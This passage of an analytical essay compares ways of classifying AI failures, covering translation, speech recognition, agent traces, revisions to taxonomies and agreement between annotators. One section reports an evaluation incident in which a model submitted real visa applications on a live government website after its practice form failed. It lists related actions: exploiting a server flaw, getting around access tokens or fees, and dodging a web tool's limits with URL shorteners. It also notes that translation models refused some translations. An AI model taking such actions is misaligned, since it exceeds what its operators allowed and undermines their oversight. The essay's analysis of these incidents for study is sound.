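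MQM still worked when evaluators applied it to general-purpose models. This is strong evidence that stable categories can come from the task rather than the type of system, and that general-purpose models don't need their own taxonomy simply because they are general.

General-purpose models create one new problem by not always sticking to the task. Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, found that some models in the same competition refused to translate certain texts, offered several alternatives or added comments. The triggers included safety concerns, copyright concerns and short inputs with too little context. Human and automatic evaluations that ignored this behaviour penalised the models unfairly. For example, a note explaining that a German word has two meanings might help a reader, but an annotator who treats the note as part of the translation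 has to mark it as an addition. The categories still work, but only after someone has decided which part of the output is the translation.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognition shows that a list can be complete and still hide the errors that matter most. Evaluators line up a system's transcript with a correct one and count three types of error: a wrong word (substitution), an extra word (insertion) and a missing word (deletion). These three operations can turn any sequence of words into any other, so every possible mistake fits. The word error rate is the total number of errors divided by the number of words that the speaker really said:

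word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words spoken

Suppose a doctor dictates 1,000 words. One system adds a stray "the" in seven places. Another transcribes everything correctly but adds "and call the police if he returns" to a patient's notes. Both systems inserted seven words, so both have a word error rate of 0.7%.

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues studied errors of the second sort in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. In 2023 they ran it on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions included explicitly harmful content, such as violence or false claims about people. Whisper was more likely to invent text when speakers paused for longer, which put people with aphasia at a disadvantage. These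 figures come from a version of Whisper that is now more than three years old, but the word error rate still leaves out the same information, however much Whisper has improved.

Burke and Schellmann reported for the Associated Press in October 2024 that a Whisper-based medical transcription tool used in hospitals, made by the company Nabla, deleted the original audio. (Schellmann was also one of the researchers on the Whisper study.) Without the audio, nobody could check whether a suspicious sentence was an insertion or something the patient had said, so a list of error types based on comparing transcripts with recordings was no longer useful.

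Researchers have since begun to measure invented text separately. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) retrained a small part of the model and cut invented text on recordings without speech by more than 80%. The word error rate on ordinary speech rose by less than 0.1 percentage points, so it did not show the improvement. The rate cannot be calculated for recordings without speech, because the formula divides by the number of spoken words, which is zero.

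An evaluator could fix the list by dividing insertions into isolated words and invented passages. The new categories would still come from comparing the transcript with the speech, but somebody had to read the transcripts to notice that the distinction was worth making, because nothing in the task itself indicates it.

Whisper has essentially one job, turning speech into text, yet it makes up sentences much as a chatbot does, because it also works by predicting what text is likely to come next. A narrow system therefore does not necessarily fail in simpler ways than a general-purpose one. Its task determines which errors are possible, but how engineers built it affects which errors are common.

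### Answers without a reference

Many requests to a general-purpose model have no single correct answer to compare the output with. If a woman asks the hospital's assistant how to tell her father that he has pneumonia, two excellent answers might not share a sentence. An evaluator can still check particular claims, such as whether pneumonia is contagious, but cannot list the possible errors by comparing the whole answer with a correct one.

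Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, argues that language models therefore need a taxonomy of their own. Evaluation of older machine learning systems assumed that a given input always produces the same output. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and small changes in wording can alter its behaviour. Vinay proposes 15 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes |
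|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | Hallucination, self-contradiction, planning collapse and looping, overconfidence, failure to follow task constraints |
| **Input and context** | Ambiguous prompts, prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in the input), lost context, unfamiliar subject matter, conflicting instructions |
| **System and operation** | Invalid tool calls, failures of external tools, communication breakdowns between agents, violations of business rules, loss of accuracy from cost-cutting |

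Some of these failure modes can be recognised without a fixed task. A reader can see that an answer contradicts itself without knowing the right answer. A program can detect when an agent calls a nonexistent tool or repeats the same step 50 times. A taxonomy for general-purpose models can therefore include some failures that are as easy to recognise as a false negative.

Other categories do need a specification, which may come from the user or the company. The user's request determines whether a model has failed to follow task constraints, while the company decides what counts as violating business rules. Vinay uses the latter category for output that follows the user's instructions but breaks the rules of the application. For example, if a hospital allows only doctors to give diagnoses, its assistant fails when it gives a patient a diagnosis, even if the patient asked for one.

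Several of the modes, such as ambiguous prompts and cost-cutting, are closer to causes of failure. Vinay also draws too sharp a contrast with older systems in places. For example, "unfamiliar subject matter" describes the pneumonia classifier's trouble with patients unlike those in its training data. The list may well be useful because it draws on published research about how systems fail, but it has no equivalent of TIDE's test to rule out a sixteenth mode.

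#### Two definitions of hallucination

Even for hallucination, the best-known failure of language models, classification depends on what the output is compared with. Vinay defines hallucination as output that is fluent but not factual, so an evaluator has to compare it with the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factuality, defining hallucination as output that is inconsistent with what the user supplied or with the model's training data.

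The two definitions can sort the same output in opposite ways. Suppose that a man has pneumonia in his left lung, but his referral letter mistakenly says the right. A doctor asks the assistant to summarise the letter:

| Summary | Not factual (Vinay) | Inconsistent with the input (*HalluLens*) |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia in the right lung" | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| "Pneumonia in the left lung" | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

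Both definitions are sensible. A doctor about to treat the man needs to know the truth, and would want the wrong lung recorded as an error. A developer testing whether the assistant summarises accurately would not want to credit a summary that contradicted the letter but happened to be correct. The two definitions also lead to different repairs, because the "right lung" summary came from a mistake in the letter, and changing how the assistant summarises would not have prevented it.

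They agree about the invented scan in the original X-ray case, since the man had no earlier scan and nothing the doctor supplied mentioned one. They disagree when the input is wrong or out of date, or when the model makes a lucky guess. Two hospitals could therefore use the same category name and find the same outputs, but report different numbers of hallucinations. To prevent this, a taxonomy would have to state what evaluators should compare the output with, which may differ between requests for a general-purpose model.

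### The visa applications

It is also impossible to list an agent's outputs, because they include anything it can do with its tools. For example, Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form when the copy failed to load. The model then found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model filed one visa application in May 2026 and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

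An engineer could list the possible errors in filling in a form: a missing entry, a wrong entry, or no submission. That list would cover the practice form, but it would be nearly useless here. The engineer would record that the practice site had received nothing, as if the model had given up. An automatic grader that checked only whether the model had submitted a form might have recorded a success. As with Whisper's invented sentences, the errors would fit on the list, but the list wouldn't explain what had gone wrong.

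It is also unclear whose specification the model violated. If Anthropic's staff, who wrote the test, told the model to use only the practice copy, it disobeyed them. If they told it only to complete the form, it did something close to what they asked, and the fault lay partly in the instruction, which they wrote assuming the practice copy would load. Engineers treat these as different problems, since verification checks whether a system meets its specification and validation checks whether the specification was right.

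The State Department also has rules about visa applications, but it wrote them for people who want to travel. Its website worked as designed when it accepted the forms.

One could instead judge failure by what people reasonably expect. Hardly anyone would expect a test to produce real visa applications, so the episode counts as a failure even if no written instruction forbade it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) takes much the same approach. It groups such behaviour into four categories, including "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The visa applications fit that category well, but "should not have" does not specify who set the standard, so another company could apply the same category to quite different events.

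The US government has since proposed a more exact test. The White House took a more active stance after Anthropic's disclosure, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Later that month, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator had set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

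A reviewer can apply this definition without a list of tasks or outputs, and only has to compare what the agent did with the limits its operator had set. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and the guidance was probably written with such cases in mind. However, the classification depends on whether the practice form was a limit or merely a convenience, because an agent cannot compromise a limit its operator never set, however surprising its behaviour. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic afterwards switched off some live web capabilities and narrowed internet access for models under evaluation, which suggests that no technical barrier had kept this model away from the real site.

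The definition also depends on the cause. The guidance excludes actions that an attacker directs, for example through prompt injection. If an attacker had used a malicious web page to make the model file the same 20 applications, the filings would belong in another category, even though the State Department would have received identical forms.

### Is general use a collection of tasks?

People who favour a single framework can treat general-purpose use as many narrow tasks, each with its own list of errors. For the hospital's assistant, MQM suits the translated leaflets, an improved version of the word error rate suits the transcribed dictation, and the classifier's four outcomes suit the yes-or-no questions about X-rays. Because each list belongs to a task, the hospital could use it to compare the assistant with any narrow system that does the same job. TIDE needs only a file of a detector's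 outputs, so it could in principle assess a general-purpose model too, if the model gave a confidence score for every box.

This approach can also cover some of what agents do. The hospital could add a second list to every task, covering actions that are never acceptable, such as submitting a form on a live site during a test. Anthropic's other three categories are exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a token or fee that restricts access to data, and using URL shorteners to evade the limits of a web tool. These would fit easily on the list because none of them depends on the agent's assigned task.

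Those who think no list of tasks can cover every use of a general-purpose model would answer that the visa applications were not part of any assigned task. The model took on the job of finding and submitting the real form when its assigned task became impossible. An engineer who had listed every possible error for each task in the test would still have had no list for this one. Anthropic drew up its four categories after seeing what its models had done, and the next agent may do something that fits none of them.

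A further argument is that people often don't know what they want until they see an answer. A doctor might ask about an X-ray, then about a drug, and then ask for a letter to the patient's employer. An evaluator could divide this conversation into three tasks and might find no fault in any of them, but would then have nowhere to record that the letter disclosed the diagnosis without the patient's permission.

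The evidence from translation favours the first group when a task has a source text or a correct answer, and in those cases the categories depend little on the type of system. This evidence does not help with open-ended advice or with agents that choose their own next step. Evaluators can still classify what they observe in such tasks, but they have to state what they are comparing it with.

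## Whether categories can stay stable and still cover new failures

Lists such as Anthropic's four categories of unintended action are based on failures that have already happened. If the list stays fixed as new kinds of failure appear, its figures remain comparable from year to year, but more and more cases end up under "other". Revising the list gives those cases their own categories, but the new totals may no longer be comparable with the previous year's.

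Sidhu and colleagues treat the trade-off between keeping categories stable and covering new failures as an open problem. They give the example of a taxonomy that sorts incidents by technology and predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Annotators using it now would have to put most incidents under "other". Though only an illustration, the example shows that how fast a taxonomy ages depends on what it sorts by. A taxonomy of harms from the same year would probably have aged better, because people can lose money or get hurt in much the same ways whatever the software.

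Coverage can fall even if nothing is wrong with the existing categories. Suppose a hospital's list covers 90 of its assistant's 100 failures this year. Next year the assistant can also order tests, and it fails 100 times in the old ways and 60 times in new ways. The list still covers 90 of the 100 old kinds of failure but none of the new ones, so coverage drops from 90% to 90/160, or 56%.

Revisions also vary in how much they disrupt. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which countries use to count causes of death, offers examples. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, describe what changed between its ninth and tenth revisions:

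| Kind of change | Example | Can people still compare the totals? |
|---|---|---|
| **Split** | One code for heart attacks became six | Yes, by adding up the new codes |
| **Merger** | Three codes for essential hypertension became one | Yes, by adding up the old codes |
| **Move** | Brief interruptions of the brain's blood supply went from circulatory to nervous diseases | Yes, if the condition had its own code |
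| **New principle** | Transport accidents, once grouped by vehicle, are now grouped by who was injured | Only by going back to the records |

Li and colleagues divided an older category of AI failures into three, a change that keeps counts comparable over time. Adding a new category is also harmless if all its cases were previously counted under "other". Counts stop being comparable when cases move between established categories and nobody knows how many moved.

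### How fast lists have changed

Microsoft's AI red team, whose members attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failure modes for agents in April 2025. At the time Microsoft called it a first iteration. It gained seven categories in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons:

- Free software for building agents spread faster than security specialists were ready for.
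- One protocol became the standard way to connect models to outside tools.
- Agents that operate a computer through its screen moved from research into products.
- The red team had spent a year testing real agents, whereas the first version was largely forward-looking.

The team reported that this experience confirmed some of its predictions, disproved others and revealed failures it had not anticipated. Its announcement does not identify the disproved predictions or mention removing any category.

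Three of the four reasons for the revision are changes in the technology or in how people use it, so better definitions in 2025 would not have prevented it. The new categories differ in how much they change older counts. Microsoft says that the category for agents working through a screen had no meaningful precedent in the first version. Another new category covers a pattern that the first version had not sufficiently distinguished from a broader one, so some cases that belonged to the broader category in 2025 would now move to the new one.

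Seven additions in 14 months is fast, but security lists may become outdated faster than others because attackers look for weaknesses that defenders have not thought of. Microsoft also describes the taxonomy as a tool for identifying what could go wrong in a system, and for that use it matters little if totals from different years aren't comparable.

Codes can also fall out of use. AdaMAST draws its codes from a system's own traces. Cemri and colleagues followed one AdaMAST list through a search in which software repeatedly rewrote a set of agents for olympiad mathematics. The list shrank from 36 codes to 16. Of the 28 codes on the list partway through, 12 had stopped appearing by the 92nd of 97 rounds. The number of failures recorded per round stayed roughly constant, so the mix of failures changed more than the total.

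That is a turnover of 43%, but the search was rebuilding the system to remove its failures, so a hospital that updates its assistant twice a year should not expect the same rate. Some of the 12 codes might also have reappeared if the search had continued. Across 32 AdaMAST lists, the first revision shortened 21, lengthened 2 and left 9 at the same length. Length is a poor guide to turnover, though, because a revision can replace half the codes in a list without changing its length.

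A failure category can be worth keeping even when it is unused. Cemri and colleagues applied the final mathematics list to the original system and to the best one their search had found, using the same 655 problems. Breaking the required output format was the main failure 16 times in the original system and never in the best one, while wrong final answers from a checking agent rose from 0 to 8. Using the same list for both systems made both changes visible. An engineer who had deleted the formatting category once it was unused could not have shown that the problem was gone.

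### Whether categories carry over to another model

A list may also go out of date because the models change while the tasks stay the same. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, tested whether categories built from some language models describe the weaknesses of a model that played no part in building them. The test, published in June 2026, worked as follows:

1. Collect the results of 18 models on 2,664 test questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Keep the 1,253 questions that at least one of four leading models got wrong.
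2. Group the questions mainly by which models fail them, and to a small extent by what they say. With all 18 models, this produces 25 categories.
3. Leave out one model and rebuild the categories from the other 17.
4. Give the left-out model a small sample of questions and use its answers to rank the categories from its weakest to its strongest.
5. Compare that ranking with the one based on all the model's results.
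6. Repeat for each model and average the scores.

The score is a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. For every pair of categories, one checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four categories make six pairs. If the rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

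Saban also measured a ceiling by including the tested model when building the categories. The main results are:

| Questions asked | Categories built without the model | Ceiling: categories built with the model | Categories built without the model, questions chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| **50** | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| **500** | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The first two columns of scores use a sampling method that spreads the questions across the categories. With 50 questions, categories built from other models did nearly as well as categories built with the model's own results. With 10 questions they did much worse, although the 0.33 has a margin of error of 0.22 either way. The ceiling is also somewhat inflated, because when the tested model's results are used to build the categories, they partly determine which questions are grouped together, so the model's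 weaknesses match the categories more closely.

The gap at 500 questions, 0.82 against 0.96, may have little to do with the categories. Two other sampling methods scored 0.94 and 1.00 at 500 questions with categories that also left out the tested model, so at least part of the gap must come from the sampling method.

These results suggest that a list need not be rebuilt for every new model, but they are weaker evidence about new generations of models. Saban left out only models from the same range of ability as the rest, and does not claim that categories built from small open models would suit models in the class of GPT-5. Testing stability over time would require building the categories from older models and trying them on the newest. The categories are also groups of questions, such as arithmetic problems, so they can show that a model is weak at arithmetic but not whether it skips steps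 or invents numbers.

A new way of using models may matter more to a taxonomy than a new model. Saban applied the same method to 363 conversation tasks of different lengths, using five models, and found six categories, three of which had no counterpart in the single-question tests. The largest of these three, with 162 tasks, consisted mostly of the longest conversations, and all five models failed it. Another contains only ten tasks, so it may not hold up in a larger study.

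### Taxonomy drift

When someone revises a list, part of any change in the totals comes from the systems and part from the revision. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes measuring the second part as *taxonomy drift*. It is the share of unchanged cases that get a different label under a revision meant to preserve the concept:

drift = cases whose label changes / cases labelled under both versions

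If annotators relabel 200 stored answers and 30 change category, drift is 15%. The prompts and answers must stay unchanged. Reynolds excludes changes in the assistant's behaviour from drift, such as when the hospital updates its assistant and the new version makes different mistakes.

Reynolds also recommends reporting drift separately for each dimension of a taxonomy. One dimension might be where a piece of text came from, such as an email or a web page, and another whether it was an order or only a quotation. Redefining the sources need not affect the judgements about orders, but a single drift figure for the whole taxonomy wouldn't show which dimension had changed.

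Reynolds has defined drift but not yet measured it, since the pilot study did not involve revising the taxonomy. Measuring it will require a baseline, because people sometimes label the same case differently on two occasions even when the taxonomy has not changed. A drift of 15% means little if relabelling under the old taxonomy would have changed 12% of the labels.

### Coding the same cases twice

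Health statisticians have a long-established remedy for broken series. They take one set of death certificates, code every certificate under both the old and the new classification, and publish a *comparability ratio* for each cause of death:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new version / deaths assigned to it under the old version

American statisticians have published such studies since at least the ICD's fifth revision, which the United States adopted in 1939. For the tenth revision, Anderson and colleagues used a large sample of death certificates from 1996. The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was about 0.70. Pneumonia remained a category, but new rules treated it as a consequence of many more illnesses, so coders recorded the other illness as the cause of death. Without the ratio, a reader might have concluded that deaths from pneumonia fell by about 30%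 when the new version took effect in 1999. The CDC, the US public health agency, advises multiplying the 1998 death rate by the ratio before comparing it with the 1999 rate.

The hospital could do the same for its assistant. All the numbers in this example are invented. In 2026 its list has three categories: "missed finding", "false statement" and "other". For 2027 it adds "invented history", for scans or illnesses that the patient never had. It also changes a rule. If the assistant writes "no sign of pneumonia" about an X-ray that shows pneumonia, annotators used to record a missed finding, and they now record a false statement. The hospital draws 200 failures at random from 2026 and labels each one under both versions:

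| Old label | New: missed finding | New: false statement | New: invented history | New: other | Old total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed finding** | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| **False statement** | 0 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| **Other** | 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **New total** | 60 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 200 |

The revision raises coverage from 150/200 (75%) to 180/200 (90%). For missed findings, the ratio of the new list's count to the old list's is 60/80, or 0.75. Suppose the hospital recorded 400 missed findings in 2026 under the old list and 330 in 2027 under the new one. The 2026 count converts to 400 × 0.75 = 300 under the new list, so missed findings rose by 10%, even though the recorded counts fell by about 18%.

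Twenty cases left the "false statement" category and 20 others came in, so its ratio is still 70/70, or 1.00. A hospital that publishes only the ratios would hide this exchange, but drift reveals it. If the hospital meant both "missed finding" and "false statement" to keep their meaning, 40 of the 150 cases in them changed label, which is a drift of 27%.

"Invented history" has no ratio because its old total is zero. The hospital can still estimate the category's total for 2026. A quarter of the sample belongs in the new category, so if the assistant failed 1,000 times that year, about 250 of those failures were invented histories.

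The coding of COVID-19 deaths shows how far the two measures can differ, and how much the difference depends on which rules are compared. In April 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a special instruction to count COVID-19 as the cause of nearly every natural death where a doctor had listed it in the main part of the certificate. In *COVID-19 as cause of death*, Harteloh (2025) recoded 51,288 Dutch certificates under the ordinary ICD rules. Under the special instruction, 48,042 deaths were attributed to COVID-19, compared with 25,173 under the ordinary rules, a ratio of 1.91. The two methods agreed on only 55% of certificates. When Harteloh considered only whether the doctor had put COVID-19 at the start of the chain of causes, and ignored other contributing illnesses, the ratio was 1.23.

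Harteloh explains that the special instruction was meant to track the epidemic, while the ordinary rules are meant to identify what started the events leading to death. Neither count is simply an error, and no one can tell from the ratio which to use.

### What double coding cannot repair

A ratio holds only for cases like the ones in the sample. CDC warns that a national ratio may be wrong for a particular age group, race or sex. *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* notes that ratios vary between countries, so one country probably can't use another's. It also notes that most European countries appear not to have double-coded their certificates.

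For AI, the more serious problem is that the systems change. The invented ratio of 0.75 is correct only if the assistant phrases one in four missed findings as "no sign of pneumonia". If an earlier version had phrased half of them that way, the correct ratio for that version would be 0.50. The hospital would need a sample from every version whose figures it wanted to adjust.

Frequent revisions make this worse. The United States used the ninth revision of the ICD for 20 years, while Microsoft revised its list after 14 months. To compare figures across several revisions, an analyst has to multiply the ratios together, which also combines the errors in those ratios. If each of five ratios is uncertain by 10% and the errors are independent, the combined ratio is uncertain by about 22%.

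Double coding also requires the original reports. If the hospital kept only the old labels, it has nothing to recode. Statisticians sometimes leave out certificates that are hard to code, and *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* suggests that this may distort the ratios. The AI failures that are hardest to classify may well be the new kinds that prompted the revision.

Revising a list of categories cannot make up for details missing from the records. *Coding Diagnoses from the Electronic Death Certificate*, a German trial of the ICD's eleventh revision, found that 45.7% of the main codes came from residual "not otherwise specified" classes. The certificates often lacked the information that more precise codes require. News reports of AI incidents have the same weakness, so a revised list of technical causes could still leave many incidents in vague categories.

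AI records have an advantage over old death certificates because language models can relabel a whole archive cheaply. A database with full reports could apply each new list of categories to every past incident and would not need ratios. But a new version of the labelling model may assign different labels, so the database's maintainers would have to compare both versions on the same cases before switching.

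### What each position predicts

If supporters of a single framework are right, its broad categories should need few changes, drift should be low, and few cases should fall under "other" even when a new kind of system appears. The Hugging Face breach fit the MIT taxonomies, which is some evidence for this. But a category as vague as "lack of capability or robustness" will rarely need revising, no matter how AI changes.

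Supporters of separate taxonomies would expect lists of failures to change faster for general-purpose models than for narrow systems, which should change slowly. Microsoft's seven additions fit the prediction for general-purpose models. So do Saban's conversation categories, which appeared when people's use of the models changed.

People who favour a shared upper layer would expect the headings to stay the same as codes are added and removed beneath them. In the mathematics run, the list did shrink from 36 codes to 16 under the same three axes, but AdaMAST fixes the axes in advance, so they could not have changed. A better test would be to relabel old cases after a revision and count how many move from one axis to another.

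If a database uses several taxonomies, revising one should not disrupt the data recorded over time under the others. For example, the AI Incident Database could revise its list of technical causes without affecting its figures on harm. This holds however fast AI changes, because the labels are separate, but it doesn't make the revised list itself any more stable.

Narrow taxonomies have been stable when the task determines the possible errors. Researchers were still using TIDE's six types of detection error four years after Bolya and colleagues introduced them. As with MQM, this stability seems to come from the fixed task rather than the narrowness of the system. Lists of causes may be less stable, because engineers can build a new kind of classifier for an old task and it may fail for new reasons.

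The figures from Microsoft, Cemri and colleagues, and Saban all concern language models or agents, so they cannot show whether lists of causes for narrow systems change more slowly. Microsoft also published a list of failure modes for traditional AI in 2019, which would allow a fairer comparison. Annotators could apply that list and the 2025 list for agents to cases from each later year and see which list's "other" category grows faster.

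## Whether different annotators assign the same categories

Relabelling old cases can show how a revision to the taxonomy changed the totals, but only if annotators apply each version consistently. The taxonomy is not yet a standard if two trained annotators often label the same event differently.

### Incident reports and the CSET taxonomy

CSET designed its harm taxonomy for the AI Incident Database partly to reduce variation between annotators. According to Paeth and colleagues, the developers repeatedly revised the definitions, examples and annotation process, and asked annotators about the conditions in which the harm occurred to focus them on the essential details. These steps reduced the variation but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

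Paeth and colleagues don't report how often annotators disagreed, so it might have been on one incident in 50 or one in five. Their account is still credible evidence that the problem persists, because one of them, Frase, helped design the taxonomy.

### People who built the list and people who did not

The 2025 study that introduced MAST, the list of 14 codes for teams of agents, reported a kappa of 0.88. Six expert annotators took part, and the researchers refined the list through repeated agreement studies. This is a sensible way to write clear definitions, but the 0.88 largely measures agreement among people who had helped settle what the codes mean.

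*Repair or Resample?* (2026), by a different team, reduced MAST to four categories but found lower agreement. Three annotators with software engineering backgrounds practised on examples and then labelled traces independently. Their agreement on the main category of each trace was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The agreement may have been lower partly because the annotators were unfamiliar with the codes. The task also differed, because annotators had to choose the most important category when several applied to a trace.

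Percent agreement can be high because annotators had an easier task than choosing categories themselves. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that look for the source of software faults, two reviewers accepted or rejected failure labels that someone else had assigned. They agreed on 97.2% of 180 decisions, but kappa was only 0.53. The reviewers accepted nearly every label, so chance alone would have produced about 94% agreement. A reviewer may also accept a plausible label that they probably wouldn't have chosen themselves.

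Annotators can even disagree about whether a case fits a taxonomy at all, which makes the taxonomy's coverage uncertain. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) checked 50 randomly chosen failures against MAST in two ways. Inspecting each failure individually left 39 without a suitable MAST code, while translating the existing labels through a crosswalk left 33. The two methods agreed on 36 failures (kappa of about 0.32). MAST therefore covered either 22% or 34% of the sample, depending on the method.

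### The TRAIL traces

*TRAIL* (2025) introduced 148 agent traces in which four people with software engineering experience had marked errors, using about 20 categories. It describes agreement between annotators as high because reviewers who rechecked 63 traces changed only about 5% of the steps. But the reviewers started from existing labels, so their judgements were not independent. In the traces of agents fixing software, annotators also found errors in only 192 of 1,010 steps, so a reviewer could confirm most steps without choosing a category.

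Madvil, Dym and colleagues found inconsistencies in these labels (*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, 2026). In one trace, an agent repeatedly sent badly formed instructions to a tool for scrolling down a page. Annotators attributed the error to the tool in two steps and to the language model in the next two. In another trace, an agent skipped a search it was supposed to run, and annotators labelled this single omission both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance". Madvil and colleagues work at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, and they tested their own system on this collection, but their examples are specific enough for others to check.

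#### Models compared with experts

Cemri and colleagues used 117 of the traces to test whether codes generated by AdaMAST match human judgement. Four language models labelled each trace. The researchers then grouped all the codes into three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system) and compared the models' labels with the experts'. The kappas therefore measure agreement between models and experts, and cannot show whether two people would agree.

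Kappa was 0.516 with TRAIL's hand-made list and 0.682 with AdaMAST's 29 codes, using the same models and instructions. This is surprising, because the experts had used the hand-made list themselves. Overlapping categories may partly explain this. TRAIL puts "goal deviation" under planning and "instruction non-compliance" under reasoning, so a model and an expert could notice the same mistake and still choose different areas.

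A fuller procedure reached 0.725. The models had to point to the step that showed each failure, and they discussed their labels once before voting. However, this figure counts a label only if at least two of the four models chose it, whereas the 0.682 counts any label that at least one model chose. The results for AdaMAST's codes under each voting rule were:

| Annotators and procedure | At least 1 of 4 votes | At least 2 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
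|---|---|---|---|
| **Four different models, basic procedure** | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.307 |
| **Four copies of GPT-5.4, basic procedure** | 0.625 | 0.630 | 0.563 |
| **Four different models, fuller procedure** | 0.761 | 0.725 | 0.645 |

The fuller procedure raised agreement under every voting rule. Using copies of one model instead of a mixed panel lowered agreement from 0.682 to 0.625 when one vote was enough, but raised it under the two stricter rules, so the results do not show that a mixed panel is generally better. Copies of one model probably make similar choices, so requiring more votes removes fewer of their labels.

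The same test shows that agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee that their labels are correct. When Cemri and colleagues compared labels at the level of TRAIL's 20 categories, pairs of models agreed at kappas of 0.59 to 0.79 after their discussion, but each model agreed with the experts at only 0.30 to 0.33. Measuring only the agreement between models would have made the labels look much more reliable. The experts' labels can't settle every dispute either, given the inconsistencies that Madvil and colleagues found.

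### Perfect agreement on 20 incidents

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports perfect agreement between two annotators (a kappa of 1.00) on a taxonomy that sorts AI incidents into six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operational failures. The incidents come from both general and narrow systems, and include a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up and an error by a Waymo self-driving car. A machine learning engineer at Meta received the class definitions and descriptions of 20 incidents, without Bajaj's labels, and chose the same class as Bajaj every time.

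Twenty matches are good evidence that these two people rarely disagree about such descriptions. If their true agreement rate were 86%, they would match on all 20 about 5% of the time. An agreement rate of 86% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.82, which is still high.

The evidence for any single class is much weaker. The sample covered five of the six classes, with an average of four incidents each, and included no operational failures. If the two annotators agreed only half the time on a particular class, they would still match on all four incidents about 6% of the time. The test did not cover the subclasses.

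One outside annotator is also too few to show how much labels would vary between people. This annotator, an engineer, had written a study of agent failures that Bajaj cites, so the two may have thought about failures in similar ways. Bajaj discloses the connection and reports that the engineer finished labelling before they discussed the definitions.

The descriptions may also have made the task easier. Bajaj wrote a simple keyword program that read only the titles and descriptions, and it assigned the same class as Bajaj to 49 of the collection's 50 incidents. Bajaj developed the keywords on the same incidents, so the program might do worse on new ones. Still, its success suggests that the wording often indicates the class. For the Waymo error, both annotators chose "evaluation" because the description attributed the error to a gap in the test data. Someone classifying the incident from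 news reports might not have had that information.

### The MIT classifier

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its language-model classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The Initiative gives no figures, says the supporting article is forthcoming, and warns that some misclassifications probably remain.

Without figures, a claim that a classifier agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other could mean that the classifier is good or that the taxonomy is hard to apply. If two experts agree at a kappa of 0.40, a classifier that does equally well is still unreliable.

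The comparison may also make the classifier look better than it is, because matching a consensus is usually easier than matching another individual. Suppose two experts each match the consensus on 80% of incidents and err independently. Both will match it on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of incidents, and they will agree with each other slightly more often than that if they sometimes make the same mistake. A classifier that matched the consensus on 65% of incidents would score about as high as "the agreement between two experts", but well below the 80% that each expert scores.

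### Finer categories

Agreement tends to fall as categories get finer. Suppose two annotators sort 100 of the assistant's errors into "missing information" and "false information", and each uses both categories 50 times. They agree on 90 errors, 45 in each category, so kappa is 0.80. The hospital then splits "false information" into "fabrication" and "detail fabrication", two of Wang and Li's categories. Of the 45 errors that both annotators consider false information, they put only 25 in the same new category. They now agree on 45 + 25 = 70 errors. If each annotator uses the two new categories equally often, chance agreement is 37.5%, and kappa falls to:

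(0.70 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.52

Splitting a category cannot increase the percentage of cases on which annotators agree. Kappa can occasionally rise, because the split also lowers the agreement expected by chance. If the annotators had agreed on all 45 errors after the split, kappa would have risen to 0.84.

Measured results mostly fit this pattern. In the TRAIL test, the fuller procedure's agreement with experts was 0.725 for three broad areas but about 0.34 for 20 categories. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified which agent was responsible for a failure and at which step it began. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Comparisons between studies are less dependable because the people and tasks differ. The results for MAST's 14 codes and the four categories derived from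 them illustrate this problem.

This supports a shared upper layer, because different organisations are more likely to apply broad headings in the same way. However, agreement does not make a heading like "lack of capability or robustness" any more useful to engineers.

### Causes and harms

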